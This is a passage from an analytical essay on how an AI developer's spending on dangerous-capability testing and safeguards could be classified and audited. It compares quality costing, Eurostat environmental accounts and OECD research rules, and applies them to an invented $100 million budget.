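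In quality costing, a dangerous capability evaluation resembles appraisal, and a safeguard resembles prevention. But quality costing assumes that everybody knows what a defect is. *Cost of Quality Examples* (Keller and Pyzdek, 2013) defines prevention costs as those that avoid future "non-conformances", or departures from a specification. A model's ability to break into networks may not depart from any specification, because the developer may have trained the model to have it and may sell it to security teams. Elicitation software can also produce a better coding product, whereas inspecting a pump doesn't produce a better pump. A manufacturer pays for many of its own failures through returns and warranties, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest mix of prevention, inspection and failure. An AI developer has less reason to do so when outsiders suffer much of the damage, as Hugging Face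 did in July 2026.

Environmental accounts are a closer match in this respect, because pollution also harms outsiders. The *Classification of Environmental Protection Activities and Expenditure (CEPA 2000)*, an international standard, has a separate entry for "measurement, control, laboratories and the like" under both air and wastewater. The *Classification of Environmental Purposes* (2024), an update that Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, prepared for the United Nations, also keeps measurement separate. For greenhouse gases, it has separate classes for prevention, such as cleaner production processes; treatment, such as carbon capture; and monitoring and measurement.

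An AI developer could classify its spending the same way. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data would be prevention, a classifier that blocks dangerous answers would be treatment, and an evaluation would be measurement. Just as Eurostat excludes weather stations from greenhouse gas monitoring, a developer could exclude benchmarks of general reasoning, which describe the model without measuring a particular danger.

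To establish an activity's purpose, Eurostat in principle looks at the motive of whoever carries it out. Motives are hard to observe, so in practice it relies mainly on the activity's technical nature, meaning its inputs, process and output. It uses stated intentions and legislation as supporting evidence, and real effects only as a last resort. The same activity can still have different purposes in different places. People in warm countries typically buy double glazing to keep out noise, while people in cold countries buy it to save energy.

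Statisticians can tell a gas monitor from a furnace by its technical nature, but that test doesn't work for an elicitation scaffold and a product scaffold, since the two may be the same code. European statisticians can also consult an official list of environmental products and activities, but AI safety has no equivalent.

Research statisticians mainly ask whether testing produces new knowledge. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* sets out how countries should measure research and development. To count as research and development, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Routine tests don't qualify, even when research staff carry them out, but developing new testing methods does. For example, a routine blood test is not research, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is.

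Under an OECD convention, the three phases of clinical trials before approval can count as research, but later trials count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. The OECD also advises against counting demonstrations that show investors and customers what a technology could do, unless the demonstrations have a clear role in a research project. A developer that ran a cyber test mainly to impress buyers would have difficulty showing that the test had such a role.

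The Frascati rules classify work by its novelty, so they are a poor guide to safety. Inventing a new test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would count as research. Running that test on the next five models mostly would not, even though the fifth run might reveal the danger. Research that makes a model more dangerous also counts as much as research on how to control it.

### One developer and five totals

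An invented developer spends $100 million a year on testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting against them. The safety team's budget covers everything except the fees for outside red-teamers, which the purchasing department books. Product teams reuse the elicitation software. Half of the testing money pays for tests whose results are used in a decision, and for simplicity the table spreads that half evenly across the four kinds of testing cost. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

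| Spending | By stated purpose | Booked by the safety team | Dual-use work counted as capability | Safeguards and tests that fed a decision | Safeguards alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task building | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elicitation software | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Test compute | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Outside red-teamers | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
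| Total | 100 | 85 | 80 | 62.5 | 25 |

The work is the same in every column, but the largest total is four times the smallest. The developer could also report $75 million for measurement and $25 million for mitigation instead of a single total.

### Purpose and department

The developer's staff would probably defend counting the spending by its stated purpose. They did all this work to find and control dangerous abilities, and they could argue that product teams' later use of the software doesn't change why they wrote it. Eurostat treats side effects similarly, classifying wind power as an environmental activity even if the turbines are noisy or harm wildlife.

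This rule encourages companies to pay for safety work, but it also encourages them to describe other work as safety. If the developer had a separate $40 million project to improve its coding agent, it could call the project elicitation research and report $140 million without running another test. To catch this, an auditor would need project proposals and approvals dated before the work began, and records of who asked for the work and who used it. Even accurate records might not settle how to classify the work if the engineers had both purposes in mind from the start.

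A finance department might prefer to count all spending recorded under the safety team, because those figures already exist and can be reconciled with the accounts. The total would then depend on how the company is organised. If the developer hired the red-teamers into the safety team at the same cost, its total would rise from $85 million to $100 million with no extra red-teaming. If it moved the test compute into a central infrastructure budget, the total would fall to $55 million.

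Managers who wanted to report more safety spending could transfer product engineers to the safety team without changing their work. An auditor would need budgets by department, a log of reorganisations and the invoices booked elsewhere. Neither the OECD nor Eurostat classifies work by department. The OECD disregards who performs a routine test, and Eurostat defines environmental products by their purpose, regardless of who produces them.

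### The software that product teams reuse

Counting dual-use work as capability removes the $20 million of elicitation software and leaves $80 million of safety spending. Someone trying to verify a slowdown in AI development could defend this rule, as Dean and Larsen do. Anthropic applied a milder version to compute that served safety and capability equally. The rule rewards a developer for keeping its safety work separate from its products, which is useful if the main worry is that tests speed up capabilities.

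It can also reward waste. The developer could spend another $20 million on a second copy of the software, forbid product teams to use it, and report $100 million for safety. It would have spent a total of $120 million and learned nothing more about the model. The developer could also get around the rule for less money by letting product engineers copy the software's ideas but not its code. An auditor would need logs showing which teams used the software, and records of which tasks and test transcripts went into training. If those records showed that the developer had also trained its models on the tasks and the test output, another $40 million would move to capability, leaving $40 million for safety.

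The OECD has a less drastic rule for things that serve two purposes. For example, the first icebreaker of a new type may both break ice for its owner and serve as an experiment, so the OECD counts only the additional cost of the experiment as research. If the invented developer's product teams would have spent $14 million on similar software anyway, the additional cost of safety would be $6 million, and the total would be $86 million.

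This seems fairer than counting all or none of the software, but it depends on what the company would otherwise have done, which invoices don't show. A company that wanted a high safety total would claim that its product teams had needed very little of the software.

The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the Frascati Manual, contains a test that is easier to audit. Under this test, companies should subtract the cost of software they expect to earn revenue on its own. An auditor could check whether the developer sold the scaffold as part of a coding product. But the test would miss a scaffold the developer never sold but used to speed up its own capability research.

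### Decisions and safeguards

A regulator or donor might want to count testing only if somebody used the result. In the example, that adds half of the $75 million spent on testing to the $25 million for safeguards, for a total of $62.5 million. The rule would have to count a decision to release a model without further protection as a use, since a reassuring result can be as useful as an alarming one.

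Britain's tax authority uses a comparable rule for software research, which the OECD summarises. Testing counts if it feeds back into development, but not if it only confirms that the software works. AI developers could not copy this rule unchanged. It would exclude final checks that a safeguard works, which outsiders need. It would also count testing that feeds back into development, which is one way testing can make a model more capable.

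Counting tests as safety spending only if they informed a decision gives developers a reason to plan how they will use each result, but also to create paperwork. A release committee could attach every test to its minutes and raise the safety total to $100 million. The developer could also choose a flattering way to calculate the share of testing it used. Suppose it ran 15 small tests costing $1 million each and used all of them, but ignored a $60 million cyber evaluation. Calculating the share by number of tests (15 of 16) would give a safety total of about $95 million, while calculating it by cost (a fifth) would give $40 million.

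An auditor would have to see the threshold and the planned response, both dated before the test, then the result and the minutes of the decision. They would also have to judge whether the result could have changed the decision. Even then the total would be provisional, because a test in November might inform a decision the following March. Eurostat avoids classifying activities by their effects partly because the effects may be visible only afterwards.

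Sceptics could defend counting only the $25 million for safeguards, since measuring a danger doesn't by itself protect anybody. This rule would push developers to build protections, but would give them no credit for finding out which protections they need or whether those protections work. A developer that spent $50 million on an easily defeated classifier would appear to do twice as much for safety as the developer in the example.

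A company could inflate this figure by including ordinary account security or spam filtering. An auditor would need a list that links each safeguard to a particular danger, with evidence that the safeguard works. Most of that evidence would come from the testing that this rule excludes. The rule would also miss mitigations that reduce revenue but require no spending. If the developer cancelled a dangerous model and lost $200 million in revenue, its ledger would still show $25 million for safeguards.

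### Reporting measurement and mitigation separately

The developer could report $75 million for measurement and $25 million for mitigation, which would suit outsiders who disagree about the other rules. It could add that $20 million of the measurement spending paid for software that product teams reuse, that the purchasing department recorded $15 million, and that $37.5 million paid for tests that informed a decision. Readers could then calculate any total in the table.

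Eurostat does something similar for environmental policies that overlap. Recycling can serve both climate policy and the circular economy (an economy that reuses materials), so Eurostat keeps its basic categories separate and lets users combine them into a total for each policy. Adding those totals together would count some activities twice.

Reporting measurement and mitigation on separate lines rewards accurate sorting more than any particular kind of work, but the developer could still inflate its figures. If it relabelled its $40 million coding project as elicitation research, its measurement line would rise to $115 million. It could also move costs between the lines. When a red-teamer's successful attack becomes training data for a classifier, for example, the developer could book part of the fee as either measurement or mitigation. The correlation test discussed earlier would not help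 here, because it compares scores rather than costs.

An auditor would need labels on compute jobs, a rough record of how staff divided their time, and invoices that separate testing from training data. The OECD similarly wants companies to keep records that distinguish research from other work in the same software project. Such records take effort to keep. ASQ describes a conference paper in which quality managers at organisations that did not track quality costs blamed the time and expense of tracking, a lack of basic cost data and a lack of management support. An AI developer could probably label its compute jobs automatically, but recording staff time would be harder.

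### Would separate lines discourage testing?

If the developer published these figures, a critic could complain that only a quarter of its safety money made anybody safer. To avoid this, managers might move $25 million from testing to safeguards and report an even split. If they cut elicitation, the tests would miss more dangers and the developer might build the wrong safeguards.

Quality costing gives this objection some support. ASQ presents the method partly as a way to find savings, and a manager who saw that inspection cost three times as much as prevention might well decide to inspect less. This can make sense in a factory, because a better production process makes fewer defects. An AI developer is less able to replace testing with prevention, because each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked.

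Reporting only a single total could do more harm, because it would hide changes in how the money is spent. The developer could cut safeguards from $25 million to $5 million, spend the other $20 million on elicitation software that its product teams wanted, and still report $100 million. With separate lines, outsiders would see mitigation fall by four-fifths. If measurement fell from $75 million to $50 million, they would see that too and could ask which tests the developer had dropped. Separate lines create one reason to cut testing but also make cuts easier to detect. A regulator that requires testing would probably care most about the cuts, while customers might look only at the ratio.

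That ratio is easy to misread, because a developer whose model has no dangerous abilities might properly spend $75 million on measurement and very little on mitigation. Developers could reduce the temptation to make the ratio look good by publishing what they tested and how hard they tried to elicit each ability, which would give readers a better basis for judgment than the amount spent.

Statisticians can keep measurement separate in environmental accounts for decades, since Eurostat retained the distinction when it updated the 2000 classification. But this doesn't prove that the separation doesn't affect spending on monitoring. The law often requires factories to monitor their emissions regardless of how the accounts present the cost, whereas AI developers still choose much of their own testing.

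Developers may also refuse to publish the split at all, which I would expect to be harder to overcome than a badly read ratio.

The OECD warns that companies may be growing less willing to distinguish research from their other technology work. It cites Amazon, which told the US securities regulator that any dividing line "would be imprecise" because its staff research, design and maintain products at the same time. An AI developer whose engineers move between tests and products could fairly say the same. It could still list the shared software separately, reporting $55 million for measurement, $20 million for dual-use software and $25 million for mitigation, without deciding how much of the software was for safety.
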